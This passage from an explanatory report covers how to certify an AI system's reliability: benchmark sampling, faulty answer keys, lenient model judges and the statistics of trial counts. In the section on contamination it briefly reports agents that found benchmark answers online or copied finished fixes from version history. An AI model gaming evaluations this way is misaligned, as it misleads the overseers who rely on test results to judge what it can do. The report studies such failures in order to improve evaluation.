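Evidence from partial credit is harder to interpret. *ListQA* (2026) grades answers to questions that call for a list, so a model can get a middling score. The strongest models' scores still cluster at both ends of the scale, while most models have a large group of zeros and a spread of partial scores. But many of the zeros come from answers that weren't in the required list format, so they reveal little about what the model knew. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes strongly two-peaked results on questions derived from 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment, but its figures are less clear. Averaged over 30 models, 31.2% of the rules had accuracy between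 40% and 60%, and only 18.8% had accuracy at or below 10% or at or above 90%.

The *DiagnosticIQ* figures measure something different from the coding results, because each rule covers about 45 different questions and so is closer to what a certificate means by a task. An assistant could always get 80% of refund requests right and always get the other 20% wrong. Its success would be all-or-nothing on each request but a matter of degree for the task as a whole. Repeating the same items can't show how much of a task a system covers.

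### The case for yes or no

The decision based on the measurements is usually binary, even if the measurements are not. El Filali and Bedar describe evaluation as "decisional" because its results determine whether an organisation deploys a system, extends its scope or rolls it back. The shop can't deploy its assistant in proportion to an 83% result. It can restrict the assistant to small refunds or have an employee check each payment, but it must still decide yes or no on each arrangement. A licence needs a cut-off for the same reason.

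Networks may learn some skills as units. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta. It learns each piece all at once, starting with those that help most often in predicting its training data. Average error still falls smoothly as networks grow, they argued, because each new piece is needed less often than the last and improves the average by less. They demonstrated this on an artificial problem made up of many small subtasks, where performance on each subtask jumped while the average followed a smooth curve. As real language models grew, error fell suddenly on some words and gradually on others, perhaps because several quanta contribute to predicting the same word.

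In later work, *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found that some skills depend on others, so a network may need broad training to learn a narrow one. They also found that a skill often isn't confined to a set of components that a researcher could extract. Even if networks do learn in quanta, these needn't match anyone's list of tasks. Handling a refund, for example, presumably takes many quanta, and a model that lacked one would fail only on the requests that need it.

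The later stages of training can also push success rates towards 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and the training makes its successful attempts more likely. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a small model's success rates on individual school maths problems and found that two common methods pushed them towards 0 and 1. The paper's own method kept the rates spread out, so learning doesn't inevitably cause this clustering.

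*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) suggests how training moves problems out of the middle range, where a model succeeds only some of the time. Success rates on problems the model had solved in one to six of eight attempts rose by 16 to 18 percentage points by the next time the training returned to them. Rates at the two ends rose by only 5 and 2 points, since a model can't learn from success on a problem it never solves and has nothing to correct on one it always solves. Most of what the model learned applied only to the particular problem. The main exception was the habit of finishing an answer within the allowed length, which carried over to other problems. These results support a yes-or-no description of single problems, but not the claim that the model has learned the whole task they came from.

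### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) seemed to offer more dramatic evidence that a model either has an ability or lacks it. The paper collected cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded, for example at arithmetic with several digits, and called such abilities emergent. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps could come from how the tasks were scored.

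A ten-step calculation might be marked correct only if every step is right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the score is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. This is the formula for pass^10, with steps in place of trials.

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step answer entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task has many steps and every step must be right, a model whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 50% to 80% can hardly seem to improve at all. A further rise from 90% to 99% can then take it from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of several GPT-3 models by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, and saw gradual improvement where exact matching had shown a jump. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported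 on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, appeared under two metrics: exact matching and a multiple-choice score that gives no credit for a near miss. By choosing a suitable metric, they could also make image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

Current agents show the same effect. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) asks coding agents to keep extending software they have already written, and counts a run as on track only while it has passed every step so far. Averaged over all models, the share of runs on track fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a piece of work to 9.0% in the last, while the share of steps passed fell only from 40.7% to 27.8%. The first pair of figures alone might suggest that the agents could barely do the later steps. The steps clearly aren't independent, though, because at those pass rates independent steps would leave fewer than one run in a hundred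 on track after five steps.

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied to Schaeffer and colleagues that people want the exact answer on many tasks, and a nearly right sum is still wrong. Other responses followed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even under continuous scoring. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, a given run either acquired the skill or didn't, and larger networks acquired it in a greater share of runs, so an abrupt difference between two models can come from a gradual change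 in the odds of acquiring the skill.

This work shows that a jump on a graph is weak evidence of a jump in ability, but it doesn't rule out that some abilities arrive suddenly. A certifier usually needs both scores. The all-or-nothing score describes what the customer gets today, while the score per step is a better guide to what the next model might do. That matters most to a safety evaluator, because a model that completes a dangerous ten-step procedure 35% of the time could be one modest improvement away from completing it 90% of the time.

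A system can also improve gradually without becoming able to do anything new. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 items from five kinds of business. The model's average success rate rose from 48% to 62% in banking support, and it also rose in the other four. But the chance of solving an item at least once in five attempts did not change significantly, and by twenty attempts the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training mainly made the model more dependable on items it could already solve sometimes, so neither "it learned to do them" nor "it could do them all along" describes the change well.

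### Does knowing how come in degrees?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true, partly because only knowing how comes in degrees. An ordinary chess player knows how to play fairly well and a champion knows better, but nobody partly knows that Sussex is a county.

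In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) rejected the division between knowing how and knowing a fact. On their account, a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows the fact that a certain way of doing it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she thinks of that way in a practical manner. But if knowing a fact is all or nothing, it seems that nobody could know how to do something better than anyone else.

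Carlotta Pavese replied for their side in *Know-How and Gradability* (2017). She argued that phrases such as "knows in part how" and "knows better how" don't show that the knowledge itself comes in degrees. Someone who knows in part how to make a soufflé knows part of the answer to "How do you make a soufflé?", and someone who knows better how to make one knows a better answer.

Pavese's account suits system A, which has eight parts of the answer and lacks two. It is less helpful for system B, which sometimes pays a refund entirely correctly, so it would be odd to say that B has only 80% of the method. One could use the distinction between competence and performance to say that B fully knows how to pay a refund but often slips. That description is of little use to a shop that loses money on every fifth refund. A certificate is about how often the system does the task correctly, which is a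 matter of degree whichever side is right about what a state of knowledge is.

### How examiners turn scores into passes

Human examiners have long had to make binary decisions from graded results, a procedure they call standard setting. One of its best-known forms is the Angoff method, which William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service described in a 1971 handbook chapter and credited to his colleague Ledyard Tucker.

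A panel of experts agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass. Each expert then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each exam question correctly. For a test of five questions, an expert might write down 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. These add up to 3.75, so that expert's pass mark is 75%. The panel's pass mark is the average over all the experts, often after they have discussed their differences and seen how real candidates did. In his main text, Angoff had the experts judge only whether the borderline candidate would get each question right or wrong. Examiners mostly adopted the version with probabilities, which he described in a footnote.

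The pass mark is therefore a judgement about how much is enough, however precisely it is stated. This judgement is difficult even for people who know the candidates. In *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked teachers to predict their own pupils' results. The predictions weren't very accurate for the class as a whole, and they were worse for the borderline pupils.

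The shop could use the same method by imagining a barely acceptable employee and estimating how often that person would handle each type of request correctly. But the Angoff method adds the scores for all the questions together, so a candidate can make up for failing one by passing another. This is a bigger problem with AI systems, because their skills are more uneven than people's. The total gives little information about which requests a system can handle, and 80% describes both system A and system B. The panel's estimates would be more useful to the shop as a separate minimum for each type of request than as parts of one total.

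### A graded measurement with a declared cut-off

The usual compromise is to declare in advance what success rate will count as "can do", then measure the rate and publish it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) has a simple version for agents that operate a computer, which sorts items into those the agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. This keeps system B's tasks apart from system A's, which is already a great improvement on an average. But "every run" becomes a stricter test as the number of runs increases, whereas a threshold stated as a rate stays the same. An agent with a true success rate of 99% on an item has a 96% chance of passing four runs out of four, but only a 37% chance of passing a hundred out of a hundred.

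A success rate on a defined task is the proportion of requests that come out right, but it is less clear that a score can measure a degree of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that someone with six correct answers out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone with four. Test scores can rank people or models without showing how far apart they are, and Lewis adds that examiners usually use scores only for pass marks and rankings. The practical value of an extra point also varies. For an autopilot, nearly everything depends on the last fraction of a percent, while a system that made scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even with a low success rate.

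A cut-off loses information. With a threshold of 97%, a system at 96.9% gets the same verdict as one at 40%, and a developer who improves a model from 40% to 90% sees no change in its verdict. The verdict also doesn't show how close the system was to the threshold, which is a good reason to report the measured rate beside it.

The choice of cut-off affects the yes-or-no statement more for some systems than for others. System A can do eight tasks whether the shop demands 50% or 99%. System B can do all ten if the shop demands 80%, but none if it demands 81%. The *CWE-bench* results show a milder contrast. If one success in four attempts is enough, GPT-6 Astra can repair 182 of the 250 projects and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can repair 184. If all four attempts have to succeed, GPT-6 Astra can repair 138 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can repair 92.

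## What makes a test a fair sample of a task?

A success rate measured on one set of items applies to the rest of the task only if those items are a fair sample of it. Even for a task as simple as multiplication, two reasonable ways of choosing items can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model.

### "Can multiply" names several tasks

Suppose a language model always multiplies correctly when both numbers have at most three digits and always fails when either has four. An evaluator wants to know how well it multiplies whole numbers up to 9,999. If she picks both numbers at random from that range, about 90% of the numbers will have four digits, and the model will score about 1%. If she first picks a length at random, from one digit to four, and then a random number of that length, the model will score about 56%. Both samples are random, and either test could reasonably be called "multiplication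 up to four digits".

Reporting accuracy separately for each pair of number lengths would be more useful. A shop that multiplies two-digit prices by small quantities could then see that it can rely on this model completely, while an accountant could see that he can't. A certificate therefore has to describe the population its test items came from in enough detail for both to find their own case.

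Supplying a calculator changes the task again, because the model now has to notice that it needs the tool, copy the numbers correctly and use the result. Success with the calculator is therefore no evidence of success without it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *Measuring what Matters*, using GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems whose creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would make the calculator part of the benchmark. Otherwise, two models' scores may differ only because one evaluator supplied it and another didn't. Alternatively, the model could answer with an expression such as 48 × 17 and leave the scoring software to work it out, which takes the arithmetic out of the task. They also warn against testing only on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle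 on paper, so a good score wouldn't predict performance on larger numbers.

When an agent handles refunds, the method of payment or the customer's persistence may matter as much as the number of digits does in multiplication. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied persistence with tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers by following a written policy and using a database. In 13 of its airline items, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, two older models, passed all five trials about equally often, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. A company could treat the two models as equals if it had few pushy customers, but not if its customers had learned that pushing works.

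The simplest way for the shop to get a realistic mix is to draw requests at random from its own records, but the sample will then include few requests of rare kinds. If 2% of customers paid by gift card, a sample of 200 requests will contain about four from those customers. The shop can instead draw a fixed number from each group, say fifty gift-card requests, and give each of those less weight when calculating the overall rate. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

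### Wrong answer keys

Tau-bench is also the best-documented case of a faulty answer key. Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of its 50 airline items out of their study because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Kirgis and colleagues independently checked all 50 items and found 25 faulty, including 20 of the 24 left out earlier. In nine of the 25, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

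When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty items, the average share of items that an agent passed in all five trials rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average agent always passed about 10 of the 25 sound items and almost none of the faulty ones. Part of that difference arises because the researchers began their search for faulty items with those that nearly every agent failed, and removing hard items raises any average. But they also checked each item by hand, and an agent can hardly pass an item whose answer key violates the policy in the agent's instructions.

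Faulty items can also make a system look better than it is. *Veritas* (2026) examined a later version of the benchmark and found 24 airline items that an agent can pass by doing nothing. The right outcome on these items leaves the database unchanged, and the grader doesn't check whether the agent looked anything up. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it tested refusals only by checking that no money had left the account.

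A single benchmark can both reject correct solutions and accept incomplete ones. SWE-Bench Pro asks models to add features to real software projects, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public items are broken. Some have tests that require details the instructions never mention, and others have tests that accept incomplete solutions. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the items are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete work that the tests accepted, or written good solutions that happened to match the unstated details, and the score doesn't distinguish between these.

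### Items the model has seen before

Public test items can end up in training data, and a model may then memorise the answers. Evaluators call this contamination, and Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. An evaluator can estimate its effect by writing new items of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the scores. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K's than on the originals, probably because of contamination. OpenAI urged other developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro partly because it had found contamination in the older SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew that advice after finding the broken items.

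An agent with internet access can look up a benchmark's answers without having memorised them. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents that were supposed to research a question found the benchmark's data online and copied the answer. Coding agents have found the finished fix in a project's version history. These agents showed some skill at searching, but not the skill the benchmark's makers wanted to measure.

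The shop's old refund requests are private, but they stop being a fair test if its engineers keep adjusting the assistant's instructions until it passes all two hundred. The final score will then overstate how well the assistant handles new requests. The engineers need a second set of requests that nobody uses for adjustments.

### The same request in other words

Customers phrase the same request in many ways, but a benchmark often has only one wording for each item. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every instruction in the 26 sound airline items and in GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling problems. They tested 15 models and divided each model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording. The models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost, and the newest generally improved only modestly. Their trouble with paraphrases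 is more surprising because most models handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool timing out.

The ratio can understate the effect of rewording. An agent that passed items 1 to 13 in the original wording and items 14 to 26 in the new one would get a perfect ratio, although every result had changed. Evaluators should therefore compare results item by item to see whether wording matters. For a certificate, using customers' own words is better still, because a language model's paraphrases may be tidier than what an annoyed customer would type.

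### Graders that miss what users care about

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as successful if it passes a set of automated tests. The people who maintain a software project usually want more than that before they accept a change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by having four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means accepting it.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

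The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. They accepted only 68% of them this time, so METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate on average, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

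The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the bug. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the style problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Passing a change that doesn't fix the bug, however, is a grading error. The tests rarely rejected valid work. When maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 bugs, they found only one bug for which this had happened. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones.

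### What a lenient judge does to an accuracy figure

Where no automated test exists, evaluators often ask a second language model to mark the answers. Mouzouni (2026) tested this in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, which proposes certifying reliability from repeated answers. GPT-4.1 marked each answer in a single call, without a reference answer, and approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong ones, depending on the benchmark and the model that wrote them. The 94% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 32 wrong answers to GSM8K questions.

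| Answers marked | True accuracy | Approved by the judge | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, programming (HumanEval) | 64.6% | 91.5% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1, film recommendations (BigBench) | 75.2% | 73.6% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU | 78.8% | 96.2% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MMLU | 66.6% | 76.6% | 38% |

The approval rate depends on three quantities. If *a* is the true accuracy, *s* the share of correct answers that the judge approves and *f* the share of wrong answers that it approves, then

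approval rate = a × s + (1 − a) × f

The programming figures imply that the judge approved 48 of 53 correct programs and 27 of 29 wrong ones. It was slightly more likely to approve a wrong program than a correct one, so its overall approval rate of 91.5% contains almost no information about accuracy. On the film recommendations, the approval rate was within two percentage points of the true accuracy, but only by luck, since the judge agreed with the answer key on just 60% of the items. Mouzouni also tried a majority vote over up to 20 calls, which removes random errors but not a consistent bias, and that approval rate barely changed.

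A shop can correct for a lenient judge if its employees mark a sample of the same conversations. Rearranging the formula gives

a = (approval rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge approves 90% of refund conversations and, according to the employees' marks, approves 98% of the correctly handled ones and 50% of the mishandled ones. The true accuracy is then 0.40 / 0.48, or 83%. If the judge actually approves 60% of the mishandled ones, the true accuracy is 79%. The correction fails for a judge like the one in the programming test, because *s* and *f* are nearly equal and the formula divides by almost zero. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a newer judge with a reference answer or a detailed checklist may do much better, but the shop would still have to measure *s* and *f* to find out.

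### Construct validity

A test can have a correct answer key, new questions and a careful grader and still measure something other than its name suggests. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the concept its makers intended. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed to assess traits, such as personality, that they couldn't check directly. NIST gives the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. Similarly, according to the research group Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a small set of well-known projects, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model can fix 60% of bugs in software generally.

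Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark makers deal with this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened out most of those, leaving 522 for 29 experts to check by hand. The experts kept 445 papers, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

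About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. Only 53% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they intended, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

The figures on sampling matter most to a certifier. Only 17% of the benchmarks selected any of their items at random, and 7% relied on random selection alone. Another 12% used whatever data was easy to get. The usual margins of error assume a random sample from some population, so for many benchmarks it is unclear which population they would describe. The exact percentages deserve some caution because agreement between reviewers was only moderate on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies published outside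 these conferences.

A certificate for a single task can avoid much of the problem of construct validity by naming the task literally. The shop can directly sample "refund requests in English about website orders of up to $100". The problem returns when a salesperson shortens that name to "customer service".

### Remedies and their costs

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, published in January 2026, contains voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NAAIMES guidance issued in July builds on it, and some of its wording closely matches the checklist from Bean and colleagues. The NAAIMES guidance asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state what the definition leaves out and justify their choice of items. It also advises them to read the test items themselves where possible, and warns that automated marking can push them towards testing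 whatever a machine can easily score.

Reading test items carefully takes a lot of work. For the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI used software to pick out 286 suspicious items and had five engineers review each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Faults in the other 445 items could have escaped notice. Language models can narrow the search, as Kirgis and colleagues found with tau-bench. GPT-5 flagged 92% of the items that the researchers judged faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 96%, but about a third of the items GPT-5 flagged and a quarter of those Claude flagged were false alarms. The researchers judged the items after an automated pass, which may have made their judgements agree more closely with the models'.

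A check that takes much less work is to run the reference solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. *Veritas* applied this to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work done through a computer's command line. The reference solution failed the tests on 22 of 66 items. *Veritas* attributed these failures to its own installation and excluded the items, since a model could have failed them for the same reason.

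Freshly generated items guard against memorised answers, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that can produce new versions of themselves. For multiplication this takes almost no work. For refunds, somebody has to write a program that varies the names, dates and amounts and works out the right decision each time. A program can work out the decision when the rule is a thirty-day limit, but not when a customer complains that the colour looks cheaper than in the photo. A thousand variations on ten templates also cover only ten kinds of request.

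Another option is to keep the items secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme that withholds its data from developers, starting with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders found the faults in tau-bench because they could read its items, so a secret test needs an independent auditor who can see them.

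NAAIMES also advises checking automated marks against human judgement on a representative sample. These checks need larger samples as systems improve, because only mishandled requests show how often the judge approves bad work. If the refund assistant is right 97% of the time, employees who mark 200 conversations will find about six mishandled ones, far too few to estimate *f*. The shop could add deliberately botched conversations, but a judge may find those easier to spot than the assistant's own mistakes.

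## How many trials does a reliability claim need?

Once the shop has a fair sample of refund requests and a way to mark them correctly, it has to decide how many to test. It wants to certify that the assistant is at least 97% reliable, with 95% confidence. The simplest test that can support this claim is one the assistant completes without any failures.

### A test without failures

Suppose the assistant handles a randomly drawn request correctly with probability R, and trials are independent. The probability that it gets n requests right in a row is then Rⁿ. At 90% reliability, it gets ten in a row right 35% of the time, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that it does any better than 90%. It gets 29 in a row right less than 5% of the time. If the shop grants a 90% certificate only after 29 successes in 29 trials, an assistant that falls short of 90% has less than a 5% chance of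 getting one, which is what the 95% confidence level means here.

To find the bound for any clean run, set Rⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for R. After n successes and no failures, the shop can state with 95% confidence that

failure rate ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded value of the natural logarithm of 20.

| Reliability to be shown | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
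| 95% | 59 |
| 97% | 99 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Demonstrating a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials. A flawless record on a small test therefore supports only a modest claim. Even if all 250 reviewed cases in Utah's rule for automated prescription renewals were free of errors, they would support a claim of no more than 98.8% reliability.

Drug regulators use the same approximation, known as the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that a side effect nobody saw in the trials can get an official frequency higher than its real one, because the bound depends only on how many patients took part. Likewise, an assistant that never makes mistakes gets no better than a 90% certificate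 from a test of 29 requests.

### Allowing some failures

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the failure rate is too high and grants the certificate only if the results would be improbable under that assumption. The evaluator can err either by certifying a system that falls short or by rejecting one that is good enough.

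The zero-failure test has at most a 5% chance of certifying a system that is less than 99% reliable, but it often rejects systems that meet that standard. A system with 99.9% reliability fails a tenth as often as a 99% certificate allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A longer test that allows one or two failures would reject it less often.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show 99% | Chance that a 99.9% reliable system passes |
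|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

These trial numbers come from the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For a test with x failures in n trials, the evaluator looks for the failure rate q at which x or fewer failures would occur just 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to x

The evaluator can then claim a reliability of at least 1 − q with 95% confidence. When x is zero, only the first term is left and the formula becomes the zero-failure rule.

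Say the shop tests 200 requests and the assistant mishandles two. Its observed success rate is 99%, above the required 97%. But an assistant with a true failure rate of 3% would have no failures in 200 trials 0.2% of the time, one failure 1.4% of the time and two failures 4.3% of the time. The total is 5.9%, which is above 5%, so the shop can't rule out a 3% failure rate. The total falls to 5% at a true failure rate of 3.11%. The lower bound on reliability is therefore 96.9%, and the assistant narrowly misses its certificate. With one failure, the bound would have been 97.7% and the assistant would have passed. For the earlier example of 188 successes in 200, the bound is 90.5%.

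The shop has to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow before it starts. An evaluator might plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 trials because a 473-trial plan allows one. A system just under 99% reliable has a 5% chance of passing either plan alone, but switching plans this way raises the chance to about 7.6%. Starting again with fresh requests after every failed test is worse, since each new test gives the system another 5% chance of passing.

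The calculation also assumes the marking is correct. The uncertainty is larger when a language model does the marking. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications.

### Measuring a rate instead of passing a threshold

A clean run of 299 trials shows that reliability is at least 99%, but it can't distinguish 99.2% from 99.99%. Estimating a success rate to within one percentage point can take far more trials. Hoeffding's inequality states that the observed rate exceeds the true one by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05, with ε = 0.01, gives

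n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 15,000

That is fifty times as many trials as the zero-failure test requires. If the estimate must also be no more than a point too low, the number rises to about 18,400.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many trials because it holds whatever the true rate is. Results vary most from sample to sample when a system succeeds half the time, and much less when it nearly always succeeds. An approximate calculation for a known rate gives about 6,800 trials at 50% but only about 270 at 99%. An evaluator who doesn't know the rate beforehand can't count on the smaller number. A developer who wants to know whether a change moved the success rate from 71% to 72% needs an estimate this precise, but the shop only has to know whether the assistant clears 97%.

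### Error bars on small tests

Benchmark reports often omit error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to treat a benchmark as an experiment and publish a standard error with every score. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of questions, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

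A few months later, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that this works badly on small tests. They simulated many benchmarks with known true success rates and checked how often the intervals contained those rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain never to fail. Bowyer and colleagues found such zero-width intervals with real models on a 20-question test of tool use.

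Certifiers of reliable systems work mostly with scores near 100%, where the bell-curve approximation is least accurate. If the refund assistant fails three of 200 requests, the bell-curve method gives a one-sided lower bound of 97.1%, which is enough for the certificate, but the exact bound is 96.2%. An assistant with a true reliability of 97% would fail three or fewer of 200 requests about 15% of the time, so a shop using the bell-curve method would run three times the risk it intended.

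Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian calculation, and consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval needlessly wide. That is good advice for reporting scores, but a certifier has a reason to keep the exact bound. The one-sided Wilson bound would allow a 99% certificate after 268 clean trials, and a system that is exactly 99% reliable has a 6.8% chance of passing all 268. The Bayesian method requires almost the same number of trials as the exact bound. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, 298 clean trials make it 95% probable that the system's reliability is at least 99%. This probability describes the particular system tested, as many people wrongly think an ordinary confidence level does, but it depends on the starting assumption.

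### Repeated trials and new items

The shop could get 300 trials from 30 requests by running each one ten times. This would save a lot of work, since somebody has to collect each request and decide the right outcome.

Repeating 30 requests to reach 300 trials would also undermine the certificate. Suppose an assistant always mishandles gift-card payments, which make up 2% of requests, and handles everything else perfectly. Its reliability is 98%. A random sample of 30 requests has a 55% chance of containing no gift-card payments, in which case all 300 trials succeed and the zero-failure rule appears to show 99% reliability. With 300 different requests, the chance of seeing no failures would have been 0.2%.

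Miller's formula explains the difference. For N items with K trials each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / N

More trials per item reduce only the within-item part of the variance, while more items reduce both parts. In Miller's example, success rates on individual items are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance is 1/12 between items and 1/6 within them. Compared with one trial per item, two trials cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

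The intraclass correlation ρ, the between-item share of the variance, shows how much repetition is worth. For estimating an average, N items with K trials each are worth about

N × K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent trials. At a ρ of 0.75, about the level of the coding agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, 300 trials on 30 items are worth about 39 independent ones, and unlimited repetition would raise that only to 40.

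The best balance between new questions and repeated trials differs by task. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, on which the models it tested averaged roughly 83%. One task involves reading simple tables, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator would therefore gain more from new questions on the tables task than on the logic task, where repeated trials are more useful. NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. They give narrower margins of error when their additional assumptions hold.

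Repeated trials are more useful for comparing two models than for certifying one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that models tend to struggle with the same questions, so subtracting their scores question by question removes much of the between-item variance. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, combining this pairing with repeated trials reduced the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. A certificate compares one system with a fixed threshold, so there is no second score to subtract. Repeated trials on the same items are enough only when those items are the entire task, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions.

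Lowering the model's temperature to make its answers more consistent doesn't avoid the problem. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, a model at temperature zero always succeeds on items where its success rate was above one half and always fails on the rest. This removes the variance within items but triples the variance between items to 1/4, which equals the original total variance with one trial per item. Repeated trials can no longer reduce it.

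### Items that share a source

Two different items can also test nearly the same thing. Reading tests often have many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

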